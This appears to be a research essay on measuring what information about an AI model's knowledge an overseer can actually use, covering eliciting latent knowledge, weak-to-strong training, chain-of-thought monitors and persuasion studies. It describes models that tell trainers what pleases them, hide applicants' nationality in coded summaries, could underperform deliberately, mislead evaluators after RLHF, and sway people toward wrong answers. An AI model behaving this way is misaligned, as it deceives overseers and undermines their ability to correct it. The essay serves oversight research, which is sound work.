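Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta proposed a score for each example, called pointwise V-information. Let g be the best predictor without the signal and g′ the best with it. For a case with signal z and true answer y,

PVI(z → y) = log₂ g′[z](y) − log₂ g[∅](y).

This is the number of bits by which the signal reduces the loss on that case. The average reduction over the distribution is the V-information. If the overseer has X, both predictors also receive X.

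Without the alarm, the best predictor gives every case a probability of 0.001 of being a disaster. When the alarm sounds, the probability rises to 0.083, so a disaster that sets it off scores 6.4 bits. A disaster that doesn't set it off scores −3.3 bits, because the silence lowers the probability below 0.001. The mean over all disasters is 5.4 bits, compared with 0 for an overseer who can't hear the alarm. The difference is much easier to see here than in the average over all cases, where it is only 0.0055 bits.

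Negative scores are useful because they identify examples where the signal made the best predictor assign a lower probability to the label. Sometimes the label is wrong. In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, "Cynthia chewed" had one of the lowest scores, −3.5 bits. It is labelled ungrammatical but is arguably fine. Scores on the sentence pairs were fairly stable across language models, with correlations above 0.8. Correlations were only 0.40 to 0.65 on the grammar data, which held less usable information.

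Several projects now use these scores to choose training data. *Quality over Quantity* (2025) ranks Chinese sentence pairs by difficulty, then trains on the easier ones first, gradually adding harder ones. *Rethinking Data Selection* (2026) scores each output text as a whole and selects low-scoring examples as the difficult ones for fine-tuning language models, though its title is an argument for coverage over difficulty.

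Pointwise scores leave several problems for oversight unsolved. A fact with only one answer still scores 0, because both predictors give that answer a probability of 1. Scores also depend on the population, so the same review, "That was great!", can score differently among restaurant reviews and film reviews.

The mean score over a group of cases isn't the V-information of that group, because the predictors are chosen to be best on the whole distribution. If the family has limited capacity, its best predictor overall may do well on common cases but miss the disasters, even if another predictor in the family would catch them all. Two predictors can also tie for the best average while succeeding on different cases, and the definition doesn't determine which one to use for the scores.

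### Weighting errors by their cost

Generalised V-information fixes this more directly, because Anwar and colleagues let the user choose the utility. Suppose an overseer loses 1,000 units of utility for missing a disaster and 1 unit for a false alarm. Without a signal, the best policy is to treat every case as a disaster, which loses an average of 0.999 units per case. An overseer who acts only when the alarm sounds loses an average of 0.1 units to missed disasters and 0.01 to false alarms. The alarm is therefore worth 0.889 units per case, out of a possible 0.999. An overseer who can't use the alarm gets 0, so rare disasters now dominate the score.

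The result depends heavily on the weights. If a missed disaster counts as a loss of only 10 units, the best policy without a signal is to do nothing, which has an expected loss of 0.01 units per case. Acting on the alarm would raise this to 0.011, because most alarms are false. The overseer does best to ignore the same alarm, so it is worth nothing. Someone has to decide how bad a missed disaster is before the measure can be used to judge whether the overseer has useful access to information about disasters.

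Weights don't make up for missing data. A test set of 20,000 cases contains about 20 disasters, and with a weight of 1,000, each one that the overseer misses changes the average by 0.05 units. Large weights widen the range of possible losses, which corresponds to B in the sampling guarantee, so the number of examples needed for a given precision grows with the square of the weight. If the sample contains no examples of some kind of disaster, it can't be used to test whether the overseer would recognise one, whatever the weight. A fact with only one answer still scores 0 under any utility, because a predictor that always gives that answer achieves the highest possible value without a signal.

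## When the overseer has no true labels

So far, someone has supplied the true answers used to train and score the predictors. An overseer that had true answers to every question it cares about would not need the model's help. More realistically, the overseer can answer some questions itself, train a predictor on those answers, and hope the predictor also works on the rest.

V-information does not account for this difficulty, because it is defined using the predictor in the family with the lowest loss against the true answers. A high value therefore shows that some predictor in V_O can turn the signal into the right answer, but not that the overseer could find that predictor or tell it apart from a worse one.

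### Two predictors that fit the same labels

Suppose an overseer faces balanced yes-or-no questions, half of them easy and half hard. It answers every easy question correctly but only 60% of the hard ones, so it uses only its answers to the easy ones as training labels. V_O contains one predictor that recovers the true answer from the model's activations and another that recovers the answer the overseer would give.

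The truth reporter and the overseer simulator both fit every label on easy questions, so no number of easy labels can distinguish them. On later questions, the truth reporter is always right, while the overseer simulator is right on all the easy questions and 60% of the hard ones, or 80% overall. V-information is 1 bit whichever one training produces, because the truth reporter is in V_O and has a loss of 0.

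Even 80% overstates how useful the simulator is, since the overseer could get the same 80% by answering the questions itself. If X includes the overseer's own answers, the truth reporter adds 20 percentage points of accuracy and the simulator adds none.

Under log loss, the simulator can do worse than putting even odds on everything. It is never wrong on the easy questions, so training makes it nearly certain of its answers. If it puts 0.99 on each answer and is wrong on 20% of later questions, its average loss on them is 0.8 × 0.0145 + 0.2 × 6.64 = 1.34 bits, compared with 1 bit for even odds. A simulator that also copied the overseer's doubts would do better, but only on hard questions that the overseer recognises as hard. It would not do better on well-doctored footage of a diamond, because the overseer would have no doubts about it.

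### The instrumental policy and the human simulator

Christiano described a predictor of the second kind in 2020 and called it the instrumental policy. When asked whether Alice is happy, it gives the answer it predicts would most please the person training it. This policy may be simpler than an honest one, which needs an extra component to put Alice's thoughts into words. A weak model would carry out the instrumental policy badly because it would be poor at predicting what pleases its trainer. Christiano expected that by the time models reach human level, the instrumental policy would have a training loss at least as low as the honest policy's.

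Christiano saw one possible advantage for the honest policy. The instrumental policy has to work out what is true and then decide what to say about it, so it probably takes more computation. But a developer who favoured models that need little computation over simple ones might end up with less capable models, and Christiano did not see how to exploit the difference without that risk.

Christiano and colleagues worked out the contrast for the diamond example in their 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge. They gave the model that predicts the camera footage a second output, the reporter, which answers questions using the model's internal computation. People train the reporter on scenarios in which a weak AI operates the building, so any tampering is obvious to them.

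To see what the reporter might learn, they supposed that the model and people each reason with a network of linked variables. The model might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while people have one for where the diamond is. One possible reporter, the direct translator, finds the diamond in the model's variables and converts its position into the human variable. Another, the human simulator, uses only the actions and the video to work out what a person would conclude, and reports that. Both answer every training question correctly, but once a stronger AI finds a way to tamper that people can't detect, only the direct translator reveals the tampering.

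This is a constructed case, and Christiano and colleagues said it was not obvious which reporter training would find. They argued that the training loss does not favour the translator. If people make any labelling mistakes, the loss favours the simulator, which reproduces them.

Christiano's informal definition of accessibility already accounted for this problem. Under its transfer route, information is accessible if the simplest model of the checkable facts also provides it, which gives a rule for choosing among predictors that fit those facts. V-information has no such rule, because its definition uses the true labels to select the best predictor.

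### From easy questions to hard ones

Which predictor training finds is partly an empirical question. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran an early test in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned language models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained the name Bob. On addition problems, for instance, the models accept sums whose first digit is one too high when the prompt contains Bob. Fine-tuning eight base models on each of 12 datasets gave 96 such models. They trained linear probes on the activations and scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random true case above a random false one.

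Probes trained on the correct answers in Bob's contexts scored about 0.862 on new questions, almost the same as the 0.867 that probes reached in Alice's contexts. The models' activations still contained the truth when their outputs were wrong. An overseer would not have those correct answers, so Mallen and colleagues also trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best type of probe scored 0.79. With the 0.53 of a probe trained on Bob's own answers as the baseline, true labels recovered 98% of the gap and easy labels 75%. The difference only roughly measures the effect of lacking true labels, because the two results come from different layers and types of probe.

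Results also varied widely around the average. The best type of probe recovered 92% of the gap on questions about which hemisphere a city is in, but 40% on science questions. In later layers, probes trained on Alice's answers were sometimes tested in Bob's contexts and followed the model's output instead of the truth. Both rules fit the training labels, and the choice of layer affected which one the probe learned.

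In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied labels that contain mistakes. They fine-tuned a small "teacher" model on true answers, had it label new questions, and fine-tuned a larger "student" model on those labels. They scored the student by the share of the performance gap it recovered, which is 0% if it does no better than the teacher and 100% if it matches a student trained on true labels.

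On 22 language benchmarks, the largest students often recovered more than half the gap. For the smallest teacher and the largest student, adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions raised the median share recovered from about 25% to nearly 80%. Students recovered only about 10% of the gap when predicting which chatbot responses people prefer.

Burns and colleagues note that a student with unlimited training data should eventually copy the teacher perfectly, which would reduce the recovered gap to zero. Some students began to show this pattern. When the student was much larger than the teacher, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had seen every label once. On the language benchmarks, stopping at the best point would have recovered about 15 percentage points more of the gap, but finding that point requires true answers.

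More encouragingly, larger students copied fewer of the teacher's errors. Future models may copy more, because they will probably represent human behaviour well, whereas these students may have had no existing representation of a small model's mistakes. The students also learned from text written by people who could do the tasks, which may have made the right answers unusually easy to bring out.

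More recent tests give less reason to rely on easy labels. *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) used the answers of thousands of language models to sort the questions in six benchmarks into ten levels of difficulty. The researchers fine-tuned seven models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine. Training on easy questions helped mostly with questions of similar difficulty. As the gap between training and test questions grew, accuracy sometimes fell below that of the model before fine-tuning.

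These levels reflect what language models find hard, which often differs from what people find hard. Kordi and colleagues found that most human measures of difficulty had little or no correlation with theirs. The strongest correlation was 0.56, with answer length on one mathematics benchmark. The questions an overseer can label therefore probably include some that models find hard, which might make transfer easier than in this experiment.

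Probes show a similar pattern. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that probes that detect true statements transfer well among simple factual tasks but poorly to harder ones, whichever prompt template is used. On a task of counting over lists of cities, even probes trained on it reached an AUROC of only about 0.8. Better labels can't fix that shortfall, because the linear family seems too weak.

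*Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (2025) reports that probes trained to predict whether a model's answer is correct transferred well between two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MATH. The probes' probabilities were less reliable on harder competition problems, and log loss penalises unreliable probabilities heavily.

### Predictors that follow something else

Predictors other than the truth reporter and the overseer simulator may also fit the labels. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested methods that use only easy labels or no labels. They trained their main easy-label probe on statements that one number is larger than another, then tested it on unrelated material.

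On one task, the methods had to identify which of two solutions to a mathematics problem was correct. Adding a remark that a character agreed with a randomly chosen solution lowered most methods' accuracy by more than 10 percentage points, while extra punctuation usually lowered it by less than 5. When prompts asked whether statements from a fact-checking website were factually correct, nearly every method's answers matched the statements' political leaning better than their accuracy.

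Canavan and colleagues suggest that the methods pick up whichever feature is most salient to the model. An overseer with no true labels for these cases could not compute a score that would reveal this. The easy-label probe had one clear success, in telling malicious computer commands from safe ones. With the larger of two models, it scored 0.87, while no method that learned from the task's own unlabelled examples exceeded 0.75 when almost all of those examples were safe. With the smaller model, the probe scored only 0.67.

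Salience matters even for the simplest facts. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test using a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun. Anyone who knows the rule can apply it by looking for one word, so the usable information is 1 bit. But the paper's method, which looks for labels that are consistent and predictable from one another, did no better than chance, because nothing in the setup indicated that "better" meant "mentions the sun". The paper also describes a task at which pretrained models are far better than people. Five annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test questions. A simulator could learn consistent mistakes like these.

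In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) try to remove bad labels before training. Using problems with known solutions, they train a small network to predict from the teacher's activations whether the teacher's answer is correct. They then use this network to filter the teacher's answers to harder problems, and train the student only on those with the highest predicted likelihood of being correct. In one experiment, the teacher solved about 4% of the test problems. Training on the filtered answers raised the student's score from 10.9% to 22.0%, compared with 22.9% for true labels and 19.6% for teacher answers chosen without the filter. Across four pairs of teacher and student, training on filtered answers produced 89% to 93% of the improvement from true labels.

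These results are much better than those of 2023, but the filter has to carry over from problems with known solutions to problems without them. It carried over between benchmarks with the same format, such as two sets of mathematics problems, but did worse when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles.

### Scoring the predictor that training finds

V-information could be repaired by replacing the best predictor in the family with the one that a stated learning algorithm finds from labels the overseer can produce. Finzi and colleagues' option of counting only networks that training can reach would not be enough, because training could reach either predictor in the two-predictor example. The definition has to use the predictor that training actually returns. None of the papers above defines such a measure for oversight, but it is easy to write down:

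F = L(X) − L(X, Z).

The algorithm trains a predictor on the overseer's labels, with X and Z as inputs. L(X, Z) is that predictor's expected log loss on the later questions, measured against the true answers. L(X) is defined the same way, but with Z left blank. If training involves chance, both are averages over runs. F might be called findable information.

Its relation to the original quantity follows by subtraction:

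I_V(Z → Y | X) − F = [L(X, Z) − H_V(Y | X, Z)] − [L(X) − H_V(Y | X)].

The first bracket measures how far training falls short of the best predictor in the family with the signal, and the second measures the same shortfall without it. If training finds the best predictor without the signal, findable information cannot exceed V-information.

The table compares the two quantities for balanced questions, with no X and a V_O that includes short programs. It assumes the learned predictors assign probability 0.99 to an answer when they have found a rule that fits, and give even odds otherwise.

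| What the signal contains | V-information | Findable information |
|---|---|---|
| The answer, in one readable bit | 1 bit | About 1 bit |
| The answer, encrypted with one fixed private key | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The answer and what the overseer would say | 1 bit | About 1 bit or −0.34 bits |

The private key no longer makes a fact accessible, because no efficient algorithm can learn from labelled examples to decrypt new messages of a secure cipher. This approach also works better for facts with only one answer. Suppose an overseer trains a backdoor detector on other models, half of which have backdoors, and the detector then gives a probability of 0.9 that the overseer's own model has one. If that model does have a backdoor, the signal has reduced the loss by log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits, whereas V-information would be 0.

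Findable information is still measured in bits and still depends on the overseer. The model's computation can still create it, and the gains from successive signals still add up if each step starts from the previous step's final predictor. But findable information can be negative, as in the table, and even an irrelevant signal can make it negative by confusing the learner. It also depends on the labels, the learning algorithm and sometimes the random seed, so it no longer describes only a signal and a family.

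V-information remains useful mainly as an upper bound on how well a family of probes can do. If the best probe trained with plenty of true labels does badly, as in the city-counting task, a probe from the same family trained on easy labels is unlikely to do better. Even when the best probe does well, the overseer still has to find it without true labels.

### Who chooses the learning algorithm?

The new definition leaves the choice of algorithm open, and choosing a good one may require true labels. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine AI agents search for better ways to train a strong student on a weak teacher's labels. Two researchers had spent a week tuning earlier methods to predict which chatbot responses people prefer, and their best one recovered 23% of the gap. After 800 hours of combined work, the agents found a method that recovered 97%.

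The agents did not see the true labels, but they could submit predictions as often as they liked and receive a score computed from those labels. An overseer with no true labels could not run this search. The result shows that a successful algorithm exists for this task, but not how someone would have identified it without the scores.

An overseer might instead choose an algorithm by how well it performs on tasks with known answers, then use it on other tasks. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports mixed results from this approach. The agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, with some settings retuned for each. Their second-best recovered 75% in mathematics but made the student worse at coding. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system, the gain was half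 a point, within the noise.

### Counting bits and labels

Other measures already account for how difficult learning is. Voita and Titov (2020) measure description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a probe together with the labels. Hewitt and colleagues explain that this measure favors representations that allow a short message, whereas V-information does not measure how efficiently a predictor can learn from examples.

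Suppose each signal consists of 1,000 random bits and the answer is always the bit at one fixed position. Someone can send 1,000 labels to a person who has the signals by sending only the position, which takes about 10 bits. If the answer instead follows from a rule that takes 600 bits to write down, the message is 600 bits long. V-information is 1 bit per question in both cases, provided the family contains both rules.

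A sample-complexity measure counts the labels a learner needs to bring its expected loss below a chosen level. If each label rules out about half of the remaining candidates, the learner needs roughly 10 labels to find the position and 600 to find the rule. An overseer with only 50 labels can use the first signal but not the second, and V-information does not capture this difference.

Neither measure removes the need to choose a family. As Hewitt and colleagues point out, calculating a description length still requires picking a set of probes to search, and the length of each probe's description plays much the same role as V. Both measures also take the labels as given, so they can score the wrong predictor higher if the labels come from the overseer.

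For example, suppose the truth reporter is 500 bits shorter than the overseer simulator. If all the labels are correct, the shortest message uses the truth reporter. Now suppose the overseer mislabels 1% of the easy questions in a way that the simulator can predict. The truth reporter does best by putting probability 0.99 on the true answer, for a loss of 0.081 bits per label, while the simulator's loss is close to 0. After about 6,200 labels, the message that uses the simulator becomes shorter, so collecting more labels makes the outcome worse. This matches what Burns and colleagues expected from unlimited weak labels.

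Sample complexity has a related problem. If training settles on the simulator, no number of easy labels will reduce the loss on hard questions to the chosen level. Xu and colleagues' sampling guarantee does not help, because it assumes that the labels are true and that the examples come from the same distribution as the later questions.

### How many true labels would be enough

Li and Cai (2026) prove in *Accuracy Is Not Value* that some true labels are necessary for a simple class of learners. In their example, u, z and v are independent coin tosses, each equal to +1 or −1. One of two supervisors labels every case with 2u + z + v. The student can represent u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z from this supervisor.

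If the truth is u/2 + v, the supervisor's mean squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student is worse. If the truth is −u/2 − v instead, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the student is better. The inputs and both supervisors' labels are identical in the two cases. Without true labels, any method for deciding whether the student improves on its supervisor must therefore be wrong at least half the time in one of them.

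They also prove that the number of true labels needed to choose well among supervisors depends on how much the unlabelled data leave unresolved, not on the size of the student's representation. With few supervisors, a small number of true labels can help a lot. The proofs cover linear learners with squared loss, so they do not cover fine-tuning a language model, which is not linear.

A few true labels would also let the overseer tell the two predictors in the example apart. The truth reporter and the overseer simulator disagree on 40% of the hard questions, so the true answer to one random hard question has a 40% chance of distinguishing them. The chance that ten such answers all fail to do so is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. An overseer could get these answers by waiting to see whether a few predictions come true, or by paying experts to spend weeks on a few questions.

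But a third predictor, which reports what the overseer would conclude after waiting for events or hearing from the experts, could also pass this test. It agrees with the truth reporter on every question that the overseer eventually answers correctly, including all ten in the test. The two differ only where even the longer investigation leads to the wrong answer, as it might if someone has replaced the diamond with a fake that no available test can detect. The overseer has no true labels for those questions, so it can measure findable information only on questions whose answers it eventually learns, and has to assume that the result carries over.

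## Overseers who do not use information optimally

V-information also idealises the overseer by assuming that they predict as well as the best predictor in V_O. Even if someone could find that predictor, a real overseer may not predict as well as it does. After reading a model's answer, a person may have worse probabilities than they started with.

### Losing information from a useful signal

Suppose the target is a fair coin toss and the signal matches it 60% of the time. A calibrated reader puts probability 0.6 on whatever the signal indicates and has an average loss of

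0.6 × log₂(1/0.6) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.4) = 0.97 bits.

That is 0.03 bits better than even odds. A second reader treats the same signal as 95% reliable and has an average loss of

0.6 × log₂(1/0.95) + 0.4 × log₂(1/0.05) = 1.77 bits.

This reader would have lost 1 bit without the signal, so seeing the signal increases its loss by 0.77 bits. V-information is 0.03 bits for both readers, because both could have made the calibrated prediction.

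The change in a reader's own loss might be called realised information:

R = L(X) − L(X, Z),

where both losses now come from the overseer's actual predictions. Findable information was the same subtraction for a predictor that a learning algorithm returns. Optional ignorance guarantees that V-information is never negative, but a real reader may be unable to ignore a misleading signal, so R can fall below zero. In the coin example, it does so for anyone who treats the signal as more than about 70% reliable.

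The overconfident reader will not notice the loss, because its uncertainty, calculated from its own probabilities, has fallen from 1 bit to 0.29 bits. It therefore appears to have gained 0.71 bits.

Accuracy does not reveal the problem either, because both readers choose the side the signal favours and are right 60% of the time. The difference between the readers matters when the overseer acts on its confidence, for example when deciding whether to run a second check. Accuracy falls only when a reader gives up a more accurate way of judging. An overseer who is right 70% of the time alone loses 10 percentage points by always deferring to this signal.

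### Two sources of error in a monitor

*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* develops a theory of such errors for monitors that read a model's reasoning trace. Here X is the prompt, Z the trace, O the model's output and Y some property of the output, such as whether a program cheats on its tests. An ideal monitor knows how likely each output is after a given trace, and how to judge every output. Seeing the trace raises the ideal monitor's accuracy by at most

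√(2 × I(Y; Z | X)),

with the mutual information in nats. The coin's 0.029 bits are 0.020 nats, so the bound allows a gain of 20 percentage points, while the actual gain is 10. A tighter argument halves the bound. The highest probability in a distribution cannot change by more than the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute changes), which is at most the square root of half the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The limit for the coin is then 10.03 points, almost exactly what a calibrated reader gains.

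The bound does not apply to limited monitors, which can gain from a trace that adds no mutual information beyond the prompt's, as the logistic overseer did from an exclusive-or. But even an ideal monitor may gain nothing from a trace that is informative about the output. For example, the trace might reveal which variable names a program will use but not whether the program cheats.

A practical monitor has to estimate which output will follow the trace and then judge that output. Its excess loss, meaning its log loss minus the ideal monitor's, is at most the sum of two terms:

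E[KL(true chances of each output ‖ monitor's estimates)] + E[KL(true judgement ‖ monitor's judgement)],

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. The first term is large when the monitor misunderstands the model's reasoning. The paper calls it the information gap, which is not the same as the usable-information gap between overseer and model. The second term, the elicitation error, is large when the monitor misjudges outputs. The monitor's accuracy falls short of the ideal by at most the square root of twice the excess loss, again in nats.

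Suppose that after a given trace, a model writes a cheating program 90% of the time and an honest one otherwise. A monitor assigns each a 50% probability. It would assign an 80% probability of cheating to a cheating program and zero to an honest one. Its overall probability of cheating is therefore 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4, rather than the correct 0.9. The excess loss is 0.79 bits, slightly less than the 0.82 bits obtained by adding the information gap (0.53) and the elicitation error (0.29).

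If the model that wrote the trace is also the monitor, it estimates its own next output correctly, so the information gap is zero by construction. In the example, the monitor's estimate of the probability of cheating rises to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the excess loss falls to 0.14 bits. This loss remains because a model can predict exactly which program it will write and still fail to classify it as cheating. A model that recognised the cheating but did not report it would also have a large elicitation error.

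Training a monitor on examples of the model's traces and outputs can narrow the information gap, while reducing elicitation error requires a more capable judge, more time to think or better instructions. According to the paper, elicitation error is likely to be the larger error for current models, because they have limited ability to hide their reasoning. It cites cases in which monitors accepted misleading rationalisations or obeyed instructions planted in the text.

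Elicitation error in this analysis is the distance between the overseer's judgement and the true judgement. If the overseer's family V_O contains the true judgement, all of the error comes from the overseer judging worse than the best member of V_O. Otherwise, part of it comes from the limits of the family. The analysis also assumes that Y depends only on the prompt and the output, so it does not cover whether the diamond is still in the building, since doctored footage can look the same whether or not the diamond is there.

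### A reader who could have done better

Anwar and colleagues measured a shortfall of this kind in a language model. They trained one model to hide loan applicants' nationality in application summaries by writing headings in capitals for English applicants and in lower case for Welsh ones. Nationality determined each loan decision. A second model, trained only on ordinary summaries, had to predict the decision without being given the code. Financial details alone allow an accuracy of about 70%, and the second model reached 68.2% on ordinary summaries.

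The reader scored 47.8% on the coded summaries. Their style was unfamiliar, and it defaulted to "accept" whatever the finances were. When the experimenters told it to rewrite each summary in its own style before deciding, its accuracy rose to 65.2%, so the financial information had already been within its reach. Without the second measurement, the experimenters would have put the usable-information gap at 52 points instead of 35. The gap looks too large when an overseer performs below its ability. It would look too small if the model underperformed on the test, which a model could do deliberately.

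Rewriting did not help with another code, which added invented sections on credit history, collateral and savings to the Welsh applicants' summaries. The reader's accuracy on those summaries was 52%. Anwar and colleagues attribute the low accuracy to the code, because only the intended reader knows to disregard the invented sections. Their explanation is correct if every member of V_O takes the sections at face value. If V_O also contains a reader who skips them, the low score means the tested reader failed to use information that the family can reach.

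### People who follow persuasive advice

The clearest measurement of negative realised information in people comes from a quiz with a cash reward for correct answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) asked participants ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone, and others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, instructed to argue for the right answer on some questions and the wrong one on others.

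People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% right. Accuracy rose to 82.4% when the model argued for the right answer and fell to 55.1% when it argued for a wrong one. With different questions and DeepSeek v3 as the persuader, false arguments lowered accuracy by 17.5 points. The model argued each way about half the time, so its average effect was close to zero. Participants knew that their partner might be unhelpful and would have lost nothing by ignoring it.

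*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) also recorded how confidence changed. Students answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. On the fifth, one of the questions they were least sure of, the model always argued against their answer and was right about half the time, so its recommendation alone was worthless. Average confidence rose from 21% before the conversation to 76% after it, while accuracy went from 51% to 47%.

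These figures allow a rough estimate in bits. On the study's scale, 0% confidence means completely unsure, so 21% corresponds to a probability of about 0.6 on the chosen answer and 76% to 0.88. If everyone had held the average confidence, the average log loss would have risen from 1.03 to 1.71 bits. Realised information would then be −0.68 bits, nearly as low as for the overconfident reader of the coin.

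In that experiment, participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. A model that had argued for the wrong answer four times in a row persuaded them less often than one that had been right four times (61% versus 95%). In a second experiment without this feedback, the two were about equally persuasive (89% and 90%).

In a third experiment, Jones and colleagues made persuasion harder. For the last question, they had the model argue against the correct answer that each participant had been most confident about. Among participants who received no feedback and whose adviser had been wrong every time, 48% gave up their correct answer. An adviser that is always wrong about two-option questions provides a full bit of information, since anyone who does the opposite is always right, but these participants had no way to discover that their adviser was always wrong.

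Feedback helped against that adviser, reducing its success rate to 21%. But when the adviser had been right on the first four questions, participants with feedback followed it to the wrong answer 67% of the time, because they had learned to trust it before its reliability changed. An overseer who relies on a model's past answers to decide how much to trust it can be misled in the same way.

The arguments also did harm. Among participants who saw only a claim about which answer was correct, 17% switched to the wrong answer, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation. Under V-information, a recommendation with arguments is at least as useful as the recommendation alone, because a reader can ignore the arguments. The participants who had a conversation did not ignore them.

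However, people can sometimes tell true claims from false ones. In the first two experiments, the opening conversation was about a question on which participants felt confident. When the model disagreed with them, they accepted 84% of its true claims and 57% of its false ones. The difference disappeared on the questions they were least sure of, where an overseer most needs help.

Evidence on written explanations is more mixed. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked high school graduates to judge AI answers to difficult entrance-exam problems. Half the answers were wrong. Explanations that argued for the answer raised acceptance of right answers from 60.4% to 74.0% and of wrong answers from 54.2% to 58.0%. Because acceptance rose more for right answers, overall accuracy rose from 53.8% to 58.3%, although Palod and colleagues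 describe such explanations as persuasive but not informative.

Whether that is a benefit depends on the utility. On these figures, the explanation does net harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 3.6 times as bad as rejecting a right one (13.6 points divided by 3.8). The study had 25 participants per condition, with eight problems each, so chance could account for differences of this size.

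*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that persuasive explanations did not meaningfully change people's average accuracy or calibration. The explanations made people rely more on the AI's predictions, but they increased reliance on inaccurate predictions at least as much as on accurate ones. People who saw the predictions without explanations showed some ability to tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones.

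The problem remains when a model replaces the person. *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) reports it in AI systems that evaluate candidate answers.

### Measuring the actual overseer

One response is to measure what a particular overseer gains from a signal, instead of what an ideal overseer would gain, and to accept that the result may be negative. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (Pimentel and Cotterell, 2021) defines such a measure, called Bayesian mutual information, for an agent that starts with prior beliefs and updates them on a set of examples. It equals the agent's loss without the signal minus its loss with the signal, with both losses averaged over what really happens, whatever the agent expects.

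Like V-information without optional ignorance, this measure can be negative even for pure noise. In one example, an agent wrongly believes that two unrelated variables tend to match. If each variable has two equally likely values, the measure is −0.085 bits.

Pimentel and Cotterell also found negative values in practice. They trained probes to label the grammatical relations between words, using representations from BERT and similar models. With few training examples, the probes overfitted and did worse than predictions based only on how common each label was. Simpler word representations already helped with that little data.

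Bayesian mutual information converges to V-information for the agent's family if the agent learns from unlimited true examples and some technical conditions hold. An overseer who trains on its own mistaken labels may converge to something else, and the participants without feedback had no labels to learn from.

Realised information is practical to measure because it requires no search for the best predictor and no decision about what belongs in V_O, though scoring still requires true answers. Log loss is awkward for people because one wrong answer given with 100% confidence makes the average infinite. Accuracy or a bounded score avoids this problem.

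Realised information changes too easily to define what an overseer can reach. One instruction to rewrite the text raised a reader's accuracy by 17 points, although neither the signal nor the model had changed. Realised information can even be positive for a useless signal. If an overseer is overconfident without the signal, a note that only reminds it to be cautious will lower its loss.

### Reporting the shortfall separately

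The alternative is to keep V-information and report how far the overseer falls short of it. Let the shortfall be the overseer's loss minus the V-entropy of its family, given the same inputs. Then

R = I_V(Z → Y | X) − (shortfall with Z − shortfall without Z).

The table applies this to a reader who always treats the signal as 95% reliable. The target is a fair coin, so the reader has no shortfall without the signal.

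| How often the signal is right | V-information | Shortfall | Realised information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.71 bits | 0 bits | 0.71 bits |
| 60% | 0.03 bits | 0.80 bits | −0.77 bits |
| 50% | 0 bits | 1.20 bits | −1.20 bits |
| Never | 1 bit | 4.32 bits | −3.32 bits |

Realised information is negative in the last three rows, but the remedies differ. The signal that is right half the time is useless to everyone, so the overseer should ignore it. The signal that is never right would be perfect for a reader who knew to reverse it. Realised information alone cannot distinguish these cases, and V-information alone would not show the harm in any of the three.

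The division between the two figures depends on the choice of V_O. Enlarging the family can lower its V-entropy, which increases the overseer's shortfall, while the realised information stays the same. A family containing only the overseer's actual predictor would make the shortfall zero, but it would generally violate optional ignorance. Nobody can list the family for a person with tools and a time budget, so that person's shortfall is uncertain even when the realised information is easy to measure.

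How far an overseer falls short of optimal use also depends on the signals that the model produces. Developers commonly train models to give answers that people rate highly, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) reports that this training can make wrong answers more convincing to human evaluators, in tests on reading comprehension and programming.

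*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that such training raised the share of responses with a perfect rating to more than 80%, but also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading someone with true statements). Such training may turn an overseer's small shortfall into a large one, even though V_O is the same and the answers are still within the overseer's reach.

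## Information that one family of predictors misses and another finds

Any family of predictors used to represent an overseer is an approximation. Researchers may use logistic predictors to represent a person who can also notice simple interactions, or a small network to represent a team. Adding one product term to the logistic family raised the usable information in the exclusive-or example from 0 bits to 1, so a small mistake in choosing the family can reverse a result. Evidence that this happens with real data comes mainly from work on fairness and privacy, where researchers remove the information that one family can use and then check what other families can still use.

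### Hiding an attribute from one kind of predictor

Fair representation learning turns a person's data into features that are useful for a decision, such as whether to grant a loan, but should reveal nothing about a sensitive attribute, such as gender. A common method trains the features against an attacker, a predictor that tries to recover the attribute from them. Xu and colleagues show that, under mild assumptions, this minimises the V-information from the features to the attribute, where V is the family of predictors the attacker belongs to.

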